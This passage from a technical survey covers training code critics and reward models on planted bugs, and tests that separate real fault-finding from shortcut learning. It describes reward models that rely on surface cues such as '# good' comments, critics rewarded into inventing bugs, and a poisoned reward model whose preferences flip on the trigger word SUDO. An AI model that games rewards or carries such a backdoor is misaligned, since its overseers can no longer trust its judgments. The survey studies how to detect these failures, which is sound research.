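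He and colleagues also ran the final detectors on the latest versions of public projects and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. For variable misuse, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were lesser problems, mostly unconventional uses of `==` and `is`. The detector flagged these because programmers had often changed them in the project histories that supplied the "real bugs". Models can evidently learn regularities in natural data too, not just the traces of planting.

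### Bugs chosen to be hard for a model

CuBERT has 340 million parameters, few by current standards, and He and colleagues planted their bugs at random. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues instead tried to plant bugs that models would overlook.

The BugFarm tool uses a language model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the model's representation of the others. BugFarm averages these weights, picks the 10% of statements that receive the least attention, and asks GPT-3.5 to plant bugs only there. It keeps a copy only if the changed statements still get little attention. This is meant to leave the model's representation of the program almost unchanged. BugFarm's bugs involve about three statements on average, unlike those in a strict single-bug pair.

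They compared BugFarm with two other planting tools: LEAM, which learns from real bugs, and μBERT, which masks parts of the code and has a model fill them in. They trained three small code models on bugs from one source and tested them on bugs from another. This table gives their accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | NatGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
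| LEAM | μBERT | 77.8 | 78.2 | 76.6 |
| LEAM | BugFarm | 69.4 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| μBERT | LEAM | 75.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| μBERT | BugFarm | 71.9 | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| Real bugs | LEAM | 57.6 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Real bugs | μBERT | 55.1 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| Real bugs | BugFarm | 53.0 | 49.0 | 50.8 |

BugFarm's bugs were the hardest to detect in every comparison, though sometimes by very little. The difference was largest for CodeBERT trained on LEAM's bugs, which missed 59% of BugFarm's bugs and 42% of μBERT's. A repair tool fixed 28–29% of BugFarm's bugs, compared with 36% of LEAM's and 49% of μBERT's. More of BugFarm's bugs span several statements, which explains part of this gap.

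In the last three rows, models trained on one tool's planted bugs did fairly well on another tool's, while models trained on real bugs did little better than guessing on any tool's planted bugs. Planted bugs from different tools may share something that natural bugs lack, as one would expect if models learn traces of planting.

Familiar code may also explain this result. All the planted bugs came from the same 15 Java projects, while the real bugs came from other projects, so the models trained on planted bugs were tested on code from projects they had already seen. Ibrahimzada and colleagues name both the different projects and the different nature of the bugs as possible causes, and their experiment can't separate them. It also tests transfer from real bugs to planted ones, which is less useful to know about than the reverse. They don't report how well a model does on new bugs from the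 tool it trained on, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by changing tools.

### Newer models and the longer program

A result from October 2026 comes much closer to preference pairs. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) studied Java methods that crash with a runtime exception, for example by using a missing value. They found only 170 suitable real pairs of a buggy method and its fix, so they showed Claude Opus 4.7 one or two of these at a time and had it write new pairs with the same kind of mistake. This gave 4,275 pairs after checking.

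They then used real bugs in two tasks. In one, the model received a single method and had to classify it as the buggy or the repaired version. In the other, it received both versions and had to pick the buggy one.

On single methods, the trained models had an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on real bugs instead of synthetic ones didn't raise it above that range, so the synthetic bugs can't be the whole problem. A single method may not contain enough information, since whether a value can be missing often depends on the code that calls the method.

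Without special training, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 69% accuracy on single methods but recognized only 41.2% of the repaired methods as free of the defect. With equal numbers of buggy and repaired methods, this implies they flagged about 97% of the buggy ones and 59% of the repaired ones. Current models therefore still have the base-rate problem, because if one method in a thousand were buggy, roughly one warning in 600 would be right.

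Results looked much better when the models saw both versions. CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small models trained on the synthetic pairs, picked the buggy version in 70.4% and 74.8% of real pairs. But an untrained rule that always picks the version with fewer tokens was right in 84.7%, so the models' scores are weak evidence of transfer from synthetic bugs to natural ones.

The rule works because programmers often fix a crash by adding something, such as a check that a value exists. Both trained models fell to about chance on the 36 real pairs where the fix added no tokens, though with so few pairs they could still have modest skill. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94% on the same 36 pairs, so the pairs were solvable.

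This is some of the best evidence that models trained on synthetic pairs learn a shortcut, but it is indirect, because the two small models could have used some other feature that tends to accompany longer fixes. The extra length is also not purely a trace of how the pairs were constructed, since a repair that adds a check also adds tokens. But preferring the longer version is a poor substitute for finding the fault, and would fail on `last_index`, where the two versions have the same number of tokens.

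The result also weakens the case for defending planted bugs by testing the trained model on real ones. A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass that test if real fixes share the same regularity. For example, planting bugs by deleting checks would teach a model to prefer longer programs, and the model would then score well on the many real pairs in which the fixed program is also longer.

Eslamloo and Roy found that results can also be inflated when the training data includes synthetic pairs modelled on the same real bug used for testing. In that setup, the AUROC of one simple classifier rose to 0.83. Dataset builders who model planted bugs on real ones need to track which real bug each copy is based on.

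### Repair agents do better

The results are more encouraging for repair. Szalontai and colleagues report that training on their planted bugs, which imitate human mistakes, improved models' bug fixing on two separate benchmarks. *BugPilot* uses a harder test, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public Python projects. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 25.0% of the issues before training and 49.9% after training on 5,621 successful repairs by a stronger model. Some of the repaired bugs had been planted, and others had been made by undoing real changes.

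BugPilot's researchers then added about 1,200 more repairs from one source at a time:

| Extra training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs an agent planted on purpose | 49.9% |
| More planted bugs from SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| More undone human changes | 50.7% |
| Bugs an agent made by accident while adding a feature | 51.9% |

Training on the accidental bugs gave the highest score, but the scores differ by at most two points, or about ten issues. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the same bugs lowered the score slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%. These results are weak evidence that natural-looking bugs make better training data. Much of the large initial gain could also come from imitating how the stronger model works through a project, whatever the kind of bug.

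Repair may transfer better than detection because the agent gets a description of the problem, can run the code, and doesn't have to decide whether there is a bug.

### When every training program has a bug

That last assumption can do harm. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to repair 5,274 short Python programs, each with a planted bug. The model earned a simple reward if its repaired program passed the unit tests.

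The models learned to fix more bugs, but they also became more likely to change code that already worked. Zhan and colleagues gave the models 1,512 correct programs with the usual instruction to debug them. The model with 4 billion parameters returned 30.6% of the programs unchanged before training and 19.3% after. The share also fell from 36.6% to 30.7% for the model with 9 billion parameters, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the one with 27 billion.

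Originally, every training program had a bug, so the model was never rewarded for leaving a program unchanged. Zhan and colleagues therefore added 1,055 rows with correct programs, increasing the number of rows by 20%. The prompt didn't tell the model that these programs might be correct. The next table shows the results for the two smaller models, in percent. "Broken" is the share of correct programs that failed their tests after the model had processed them.

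| Training | Correct code left alone (4B / 9B) | Correct code broken (4B / 9B) | Buggy code fixed (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 / 36.6 | 19.3 / 18.7 | 36.5 / 41.2 |
| Unit-test reward | 19.3 / 30.7 | 17.8 / 11.4 | 55.1 / 63.9 |
| Unit-test reward plus clean rows | 73.7 / 71.8 | 7.9 / 7.9 | 50.6 / 61.3 |
| PreciseCoder, no clean rows | 48.0 / 51.6 | 13.5 / 11.8 | 55.3 / 62.5 |

With the clean rows, the 4B model left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged, almost four times as many as with the unit-test reward alone, and broke fewer than half as many. But the share of buggy programs it fixed fell by 4.5 percentage points, and the 9B model's share fell by 2.6.

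The comparison with PreciseCoder, at 48.0%, is less direct because PreciseCoder changes the reward instead of the data. It gives extra reward for edits that repair the fault without touching other lines. It checks this by putting each of the model's edits into an otherwise correct program and running the tests. PreciseCoder avoided the drop in success on buggy code that came with adding clean rows, but it leaves correct code unchanged much less often.

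On the clean rows, the model lost reward for every line it changed, because a harmless rewrite of a correct program would otherwise have scored as well as no rewrite. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of clean programs and this penalty, not the effect of clean programs alone. The 4B model also made smaller edits to buggy programs, with the average falling from 13.8 lines to 3.8, even though those rows had no penalty for long edits.

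Some of the needless editing occurs because the models are following the prompt, which in these tests calls the program "buggy code" even when it is correct. When Zhan and colleagues instead asked the models to check for a bug first and change nothing if they found none, the untrained 4B model left 68.3% of correct programs unchanged. The one trained with the unit-test reward left only 51.4% unchanged, so the better prompt didn't fully remove the tendency to edit that training had added.

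The habit also appears in real projects. Zhan and colleagues gave the 27B models issues from SWE-bench Verified whose fix was already in place. The untrained model broke 11.0% of these projects, the model trained with the unit-test reward broke 13.1%, and PreciseCoder broke 8.9%. Both kinds of training helped on unsolved issues. At 9B, the share solved rose from 25.9% to 28.1% with the unit-test reward and to 32.7% with PreciseCoder. Training on one-line planted bugs can evidently improve real repair while also teaching a bad habit.

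The presence of a bug in every example is a trace of how the whole dataset was built. A builder can find a missing comment by comparing the chosen and rejected code in a pair, but that comparison won't reveal a trace that every example shares. This trace distinguishes the training data from the code a model reads elsewhere, most of which has no bug of the kind it learned to fix. Formatting both programs the same way or stripping every comment wouldn't remove it.

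Single-bug pairs have the same property, because exactly one of the two programs is supposed to be faulty. A reward model gains nothing from learning this, since a constant shared by all pairs cancels out of the margin between the two programs' scores. The property causes problems when a model has to make an absolute judgement. A judge that always had to name a loser during training was never trained to say that both programs are fine, and a developer who uses its scores to flag individual programs will face the same base rates as He and colleagues' detectors.

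## Critics trained on bugs planted by people

A critic has to describe the bug it finds, so it can't earn much reward just by noticing that someone has edited the program. The best-documented critic trained on planted bugs is CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to help people rate ChatGPT's code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that they paid programmers to plant the bugs by hand, and trained classifiers to look for traces the planting might have left.

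### Planting by hand

The programs were ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests, mostly short pieces of Python. A contractor edited a subtle bug into an answer and then wrote an explanation of it, as if they had caught it in code review. One example starts from a function that makes a list of `n` empty lists:

```python
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # original
    return [[]] * n                 # altered
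```

Both versions print the same result, but the altered one contains the same empty list `n` times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

The contractor also had to test the bug against an existing critic, and plant a trickier one if the critic caught it in all three tries. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to spot. The existing critic was ChatGPT at first, and later an early CriticGPT.

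This filter is fairly mild. If a critic catches a bug with probability q on each try, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − q³, so a bug that it catches 80% of the time still passes about half the time. The filter should remove most bugs with an obvious giveaway, such as a comment announcing them, but it would let through bugs with traces that the critic hasn't yet learned to use.

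### The preference pairs are pairs of critiques

After planting a bug, the contractor ranked four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three, and the fourth was the contractor's own explanation of the bug. The contractor scored each critique on whether it found the planted bug, missed anything severe, or included nitpicks or made-up problems. Each critique also got an overall rating from the contractor.

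A reward model then learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Each preference pair was therefore two critiques of the same program, and the original program wasn't part of the comparison.

Planting a bug makes the ranking of critiques more reliable because raters know what is wrong with the program. A rater without that knowledge may be unable to verify an obscure claim, and may overlook a problem that every critique missed. Raters who knew about a planted bug agreed with each other considerably more often than raters comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code.

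This design prevents the reward model from taking the simplest shortcut, which is to pick the better critique using only a trace of planting. Suppose one critique of the faulty `last_index` points out that the loop never checks position 0, while another criticizes the variable names. If planting had removed a comment from the program, the comment would be missing for both critiques, so the reward model couldn't use its absence to choose between them. A trace could still help the critic find the right line. If the contractors' edits left slightly odd spacing, for example, a critic could learn to look there first, but it would still have to explain the fault.

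The critiques may also contain traces of who wrote them. The contractors' explanations averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques of altered programs. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. A reward model could learn from this to prefer short critiques that sound human. McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, but people can recognize their own words, and there is no reported test for this shortcut.

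### Classifiers that look for altered code

To check that the planted bugs weren't trivial to detect, McAleese and colleagues trained "discriminators", language models that read one program and estimate the probability that it is good rather than altered. The test had equal numbers of good and altered programs, so guessing would score 50%. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. The accuracies appear only in a graph, which covers several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute.

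Small models did poorly, so crude traces can't have been common, because a small model can easily learn to notice a stray marker or a comment containing the word "bug". A rarer trace could still be there. If 20% of the altered programs had some telltale feature and none of the originals did, a classifier using only that feature would reach 60% accuracy, which might well count as struggling.

The better results for large models are ambiguous. A large model may pick out altered programs because it understands the bug or because it notices subtler signs of editing, and accuracy alone can't show which. McAleese and colleagues wanted the best possible classifier, so they also trained it on a large amount of other good and bad code. That probably helped it learn about bugs in general, which makes its successes even weaker evidence that it detected traces of editing.

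In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This is some evidence that in those cases the critics didn't need whatever signs the classifier relied on. McAleese and colleagues drew a different conclusion, that training a classifier is a poor way to extract all the information a model has about a program's faults.

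### Results on natural bugs

The natural test set consisted of ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored low, with a clear description of the problem. Raters compared critiques of these answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided programmer | 62.8% |
| Programmer with CriticGPT against an unaided programmer | 60.4% |
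| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The unaided programmers were a fair baseline, since they reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The sampling error is modest, as a conventional 95% interval for the first figure runs from roughly 58% to 67%.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. A person had already caught every bug in the natural set, so these bugs are easier for people, and the human critiques were stronger. The lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT is worse at natural bugs. Because of the same selection, the set provides little evidence about natural bugs that people overlook.

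The comparison with ChatGPT gives clearer evidence of a gap. The full CriticGPT writes critiques using a search that repeatedly makes the model quote another piece of the code and comment on it, then picks from 28 candidates by the reward model's score, adjusted for length. Without this search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

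That comparison is somewhat unfair to CriticGPT, because the production version of ChatGPT had much more training. McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of ChatGPT with similar amounts of data and computing power. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more of the natural problems than this version and made fewer spurious claims.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of *unaltered* code. These critics did much worse than CriticGPT on both planted and natural bugs. This is the study's best evidence that the planted bugs taught CriticGPT something about real faults, since a critic that had mainly learned traces of planting should gain little on programs without them. But GPT-4, not people, scored this comparison. The reported lengths also imply that the full data had about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones, so dropping the altered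 programs may have cut the data by more than half. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics did worse because raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code.

Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two model-written solutions passed the tests, without running either.

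### Invented bugs

CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. Programmers working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than it did alone, partly because they often deleted its comments, but more than people working without it. McAleese and colleagues say that the absolute rate of invented problems is still quite high. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading an invented problem.

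Both test sets contain only programs with a known bug, so they measure how often a critic adds a false claim to a review of faulty code, but not how often it objects to correct code. CriticGPT was never tested on real code in which clean functions greatly outnumber buggy ones, where He and colleagues' detectors did so badly.

The closest thing to such a test used ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", mostly from tasks that didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. So CriticGPT did find real errors outside programming, where signs of edited Python can't have helped it. But about three-quarters of its reports didn't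 lead to a substantially lower rating, and some of those that did may have persuaded the reviewer despite being wrong.

### Why training on planted bugs worked better here

Several features of CriticGPT's training could explain why it did better on natural bugs than earlier detectors. McAleese and colleagues tested only parts of these explanations:

| Possible reason | What they tested |
|---|---|
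| People planted the bugs | No comparison with bugs from rules or models |
| Contractors looked for bugs that a critic missed | The bugs became subtler, but no critic trained without this step |
| Each bug came with a written explanation | Raters agreed more with a reference bug, but no critic trained on planted bugs without explanations |
| Some training programs had no planted bug | Only the reverse, a critic trained on no planted bugs |
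| The model was large | Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, but the scale experiment didn't cover natural ones |

The size of the model probably matters a lot. Before any special training as a critic, ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the programmers did. Such a model can already recognize many bugs, so training on planted ones mostly has to teach it to report them. The much smaller detector built by He and colleagues had to learn what a bug looks like from the planted examples.

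Having people plant the bugs probably helped too. A programmer trying to fool a critic would be unlikely to point out the bug in the code, as GPT-4 did in some of the programs Szalontai and colleagues examined. But people also have habits, and the errors that CriticGPT learned to leave out were those that contractors seldom planted.

Part of the apparent improvement comes from an easier test. McAleese and colleagues mostly compared critiques of programs known to be faulty, rather than measuring how many of a critic's warnings are correct when bugs are rare. A critic could win 63% of those comparisons and still give many false warnings on a large codebase.

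### Later critics and the bugs they learned from

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant subtle bugs that resemble natural errors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* does this for repair agents, and reports that simply prompting a model for bugs produced superficial one-line changes from which the repair agent learned little.

*SPC* (2025) applies the idea to critics that check steps of reasoning instead of code. A "sneaky generator" replaces one step of a correct solution with a wrong one, and the critic learns to catch it. To check the label, another model finishes the solution several times from each version of the step. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. This check serves the same purpose as a failing unit test, and likewise favours mistakes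 with drastic effects.

The reward can also make a critic invent bugs, even when half of its training programs are correct. *Honesty Is a Race* varied the reward r for a working counterexample relative to the guaranteed reward b for answering CORRECT. If a model's counterexamples work with probability p, reporting a bug in a faulty program brings a higher average reward than answering CORRECT when pr/b is above 1. With this ratio at 2, two small code models recognized correct programs about as often as before the training. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, although a false report was never rewarded. The larger reward for reporting bugs in faulty programs had also made the models report bugs in correct ones. With a ratio well below 1, the models instead learned to call faulty programs correct. Both the training and the test used mutants, so these results don't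 show how the models would do on natural bugs.

*Sphinx* (2026) trains reviewers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. A language model writes its own version of the change, and the pipeline turns the differences between that version and the merged one into review comments. This avoids asking anyone to plant a bug, but it compares a model's code with code usually written by the project's developers, so differences in style could end up in the comments as if they were faults.

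Other projects don't use planted bugs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critic when its feedback helps a fixed code-writing model correct its program. The reward depends on whether the revised program works, so the critic can't gain reward by spotting traces of planting. *CRScore++* (2025) gets its rewards from a teacher model and from tools that flag suspicious code. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses DPO on pairs that compare guidance for a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher.

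OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT is a code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. They accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and tested the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In use, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues don't say what bugs the reviewer trained on, so its success isn't evidence for or against training on planted bugs.

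Their experience does support the original reason for planting bugs. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz had sometimes dismissed a comment, then found after an hour of digging that it was right. A rater who planted the bug can skip most of that work.

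Natural bugs are now easier to get for testing. Cognition, which makes coding agents, tested its bug detector SWE-check on held-out tasks from its training pipeline and separately on bugs from its own codebase. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) introduced a public benchmark of 1,800 review tasks from 100 codebases, using bugs that human reviewers had pointed out and programmers had then addressed. AI reviewers caught 47.7% of these bugs at first, and the share rose steadily over six months of new models in 2026. As with CriticGPT's natural test set, a person had already noticed every bug in the benchmark.

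## Tests that separate finding the fault from spotting the trace

Accuracy on held-out single-bug pairs doesn't show whether a judge follows the programs' logic or counts comments. To find out, a builder can hide the logic, compare planted bugs with historical ones, move the trace of planting to the bug-free program, or test on natural bugs.

### Hiding the logic

The easiest test needs only the data. The builder trains a small classifier to tell chosen from rejected code using surface features, such as the number of comments, the length, the spacing and the type of edit. The classifier is given no information about what the programs do, so if its accuracy is well above 50%, the pairs contain a trace that a model could use.

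The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, which shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. It was right about 67% of the time on one popular dataset, where guessing gives about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had habits that the classifier could pick up, such as using words like "nobody" in contradictions.

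The two versions of `last_index` have the same line count, variable names and spacing, but `-1` is one character longer than `0`. In a single pair, this difference is harmless. But if the builder planted every bug by changing `-1` to `0`, the original would always be one character longer, and a classifier that only counts characters would get every pair right.

The type of edit is an awkward feature to include. Recording only that the versions differ in a number doesn't help the classifier pick the original. Adding the values, such as `-1` in one version and `0` in the other, may help a lot, but it also gives the classifier part of the fault, so a high score no longer points to a trace alone. It makes sense to run the test both with and without the values.

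The result also helps interpret a trained judge's score. If planting removed the comment from 40% of the copies, counting comments and guessing when they don't differ gets about 70% of the pairs right. A judge that gets 90% right must be right on at least 83% of the pairs where the comments don't differ, so comments can't explain its whole score.

A classifier score near 50% rules out shortcuts based only on the features the builder thought of. A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the trained model uses it. Curci and colleagues ran this kind of test with a formatting classifier on pairs written by two different models. Nobody seems to have published one for a large collection of planted bugs, although it would take almost no resources.

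The maths pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), a popular benchmark for reward models, have an extreme trace. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every chosen answer puts its result in a LaTeX box, while every rejected answer puts it under the heading "Answer". A classifier that checked only for the box would score 100% on these pairs.

### Comparing planted bugs with historical ones

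Another approach is to show judges a bug and ask whether someone planted it. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 700 of the bugs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had planted in six Java projects, matched with 700 historical bugs by project and size of edit.

The judges were two models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They saw each bug as a patch, a list of changes that turns working code into buggy code. For historical bugs, Qi and colleagues made the patch by reversing the fix. They standardized the formatting and hid the commit messages, but left the comments in the code. Each judge rated every patch on its own three times, then picked the more realistic patch from each matched pair, once in each order.

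A score near 50% could just mean that the judges are bad at the task. Qi and colleagues therefore added conspicuous traces, such as unnecessary helper functions and unnatural comments, to the planted bugs in 100 of the pairs. With these controls, the two judges made 11,600 judgments.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Terra correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planted or historical, one patch at a time | 51.7% | 52.1% |
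| Planted and historical side by side | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| Side by side, with conspicuous traces added | 92.0% | 84.5% |

Crude traces must therefore have been rare in the planted bugs. A faint signal may remain, since the 90% confidence intervals for single patches lie just above 50% (50.1–53.4% and 50.5–53.7%). The judges also gave inconsistent verdicts on about 60% of the patches across the three tries.

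This is weaker evidence about what a model would learn in training. The judges had no labelled examples, so they had to guess what planting looks like. A model in preference training sees thousands of labelled pairs, so it can pick up a consistent difference that nobody would think to look for.

The judges also had no memory of earlier cases, so they couldn't notice repetition. One patch that changes `-1` to `0` in `last_index` looks like a mistake anyone could make, but a thousand such patches would suggest that a rule produced them. Repetition is a real possibility in *WitnessGym*, which has only ten types of bug and inverts or weakens a guard condition in more than half of its 1,300 cases.

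Qi and colleagues matched the size of the edits and standardized the format, which removed two possible traces before the test began. Removing them is fair only if a builder does the same to the training data. The planted patches were also large, partly because they had the model rewrite the code around each bug. In a subset of 400 cases, even those with the least rewriting averaged 65 changed lines, so the results may not apply to one-token bugs.

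Qi and colleagues built the bugs to check whether coding agents can write a test that triggers a known bug, and didn't use them as training pairs. A stricter version of their experiment would train a classifier to separate programs with planted bugs from programs with historical ones. Both kinds of program are faulty, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by noticing a bug, whereas McAleese and colleagues' discriminators could.

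If judges can easily tell planted bugs from historical ones, they may be relying on the mistake itself, such as a randomly chosen variable, rather than on a stray comment. Even if they can't, both kinds of bug may share a regularity that a model can exploit. For example, the buggy version may be shorter because it lacks a check.

### Moving the trace to the buggy program

Reversal tests the trained model directly. If the comment marked the correct program during training, the builder removes it from the correct version of `last_index` and adds it to the buggy one:

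```python
    # walk backwards, so the first match is the last position
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, 0, -1):
```

If the model now prefers the buggy version, its preference has moved with the comment. The comment should describe both versions equally well, because one such as "checks every position" would be false here and would test whether the model relies on the comment's claims.

Suppose a model gets a share A of the pairs right with the trace in its usual place, and a share B right with the trace reversed. Then its choice depended on the trace in at least A − B of the pairs, and it got at least A + B − 1 right both ways. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in the maths pairs, a reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. So its choice depended on the format in more than 22% of the pairs, but it got more than 68% right whichever answer had the box. This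 is good evidence that the reward model relied on a trace, although it's unclear where it learned to do so.

Some traces can't be moved because they are part of the edit. If every planted bug changes `-1` to `0` in a backward loop, the builder needs a loop where the same edit is harmless:

```python
def last_repeat(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)-1, -1, -1):
        if i > 0 and xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
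            return i
    return -1
```

This function returns the last position whose value equals the one before it. Changing the second argument of `range` to `0` skips only position 0, which the condition `i > 0` excludes anyway, so both versions always return the same result. Builders normally discard such equivalent mutants, but they are useful here. A judge that follows the loop should score the two versions about equally. If it prefers the original by as much as it does for `last_index`, it is reacting to the edit rather than the bug. It might also prefer the original because it saw that program in pretraining, which this test would also detect.

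Passing the test shows only that the model doesn't rely on the particular trace the builder moved. Failing shows that it does rely on that trace, but showing that it learned this from the planted bugs requires a comparison with a model trained on clean pairs.

#### Reversal on code

Wu and colleagues also tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench's Python pairs, whose rejected programs contain planted bugs. In one test, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the buggy one. In another, they added each program's code to the other after the final `return`, where it never runs. They tried 28 kinds of change in total, including changes to chat, maths and safety examples. They report large drops in accuracy across these changes, in many cases to below chance.

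*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested language models as judges of code in five programming languages. Comments declaring the code correct, claims of authority and longer variable names tended to raise the scores, and every judge was highly susceptible to such cues.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a reversal test from contest programs that models had written, so the bugs are natural. They added misleading cues in favour of the incorrect programs and against the correct ones. Paul and colleagues ran this test on their Themis reward models, which were trained partly on planted bugs. The next table compares the Python results with accuracy on ordinary correctness pairs from their own benchmark.

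| Themis model | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 77.0% | 53.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| 4 billion | 89.7% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 91.8% | 74.5% |
| 14 billion | 92.7% | 79.3% |
| 32 billion | 94.3% | 83.0% |

When the cues are misleading, the smallest model does little better than guessing, while the largest still does fairly well. The columns use different programs, so the gap between columns doesn't measure the effect of the cues alone. Planted bugs make up only about a sixth of the Themis training pairs, and Paul and colleagues didn't train a version without planted bugs, so the results can't show whether these bugs made the models easier or harder to mislead.

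#### Warnings and endorsements in chat

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports clearer numbers, but for chat answers. It took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly, then added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The table shows how often this reversed the model's preference.

| Reward model | Safety pairs | Truthfulness pairs |
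|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 76.0% | 99.4% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 26.6% | 23.9% |

These figures overstate the effect of any one phrase, because the researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases and counted a success if any of them worked. If each pair independently had a 20% chance of working, at least one of five would work 67% of the time. The 99.4% also rests on only about 155 truthfulness pairs, the 14.4% that Beaver-7B had originally ranked correctly. And a warning that an answer is harmful is a claim about its content, unlike odd spacing or a missing comment.

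Poisoned-Reward-7B is relevant to construction traces despite its low figures, because its makers deliberately poisoned 10% of its training examples so that the word SUDO in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding that word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences on the safety pairs and 96.9% on the truthfulness pairs. A reward model can therefore learn to depend on a single word in its preference data, and a reversal test can reveal this if the tester knows which word to try.

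### Testing on natural bugs

The last approach is to train on planted bugs and test on natural ones. For example, a judge trained on pairs like `last_index` might have to compare a programmer's real loop, which skipped an element, with the fixed version.

Failing on natural bugs doesn't prove that the judge learned traces of planting, because those bugs may be of different kinds from the planted ones, as they probably were for He and colleagues' detectors. A judge can also pass by relying on a surface feature that predicts the answer on real pairs too, as length did on Eslamloo and Roy's pairs. It's therefore worth running the surface-feature classifier on the natural test set as well, and checking how the judge does on the pairs that classifier gets wrong.

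The scoring can be stricter as well. PrimeVul, a 2024 collection of real C and C++ functions with security flaws, pairs some of them with their fixed versions. A model judges each function separately and gets credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one. For `last_index`, it would have to flag the loop that stops before position 0 and accept the loop that doesn't. A model that flags everything scores zero, while random guessing scores 25% on average. GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing in PrimeVul's strictest setting.

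Newer models do better at spotting flaws, but they still have trouble clearing fixed code. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared only 41.2% of the repaired methods in Eslamloo and Roy's test, so under PrimeVul's rule they could have earned credit for at most 41.2% of the pairs.

A builder who has no natural bugs can at least test on bugs from a different planter. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports a similar test of a detector trained to recognize altered answers from a reward model's internal features. The detector was right 94.6% of the time when GPT-4o had paraphrased the answers, as in its training data, but only 72.5% when Claude had. When the alteration was an appended phrase, new wording cut its accuracy from 93.9% to 83.1%. Part of the detector's apparent skill was probably familiarity with one rewriter's style or one set of phrases.

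### What common benchmarks can reveal

Many developers rely on public benchmarks instead of running these tests. A benchmark made of planted bugs may reward the same shortcut as the training data, so the source of a benchmark's rejected programs matters.

| Benchmark | Source of the rejected code |
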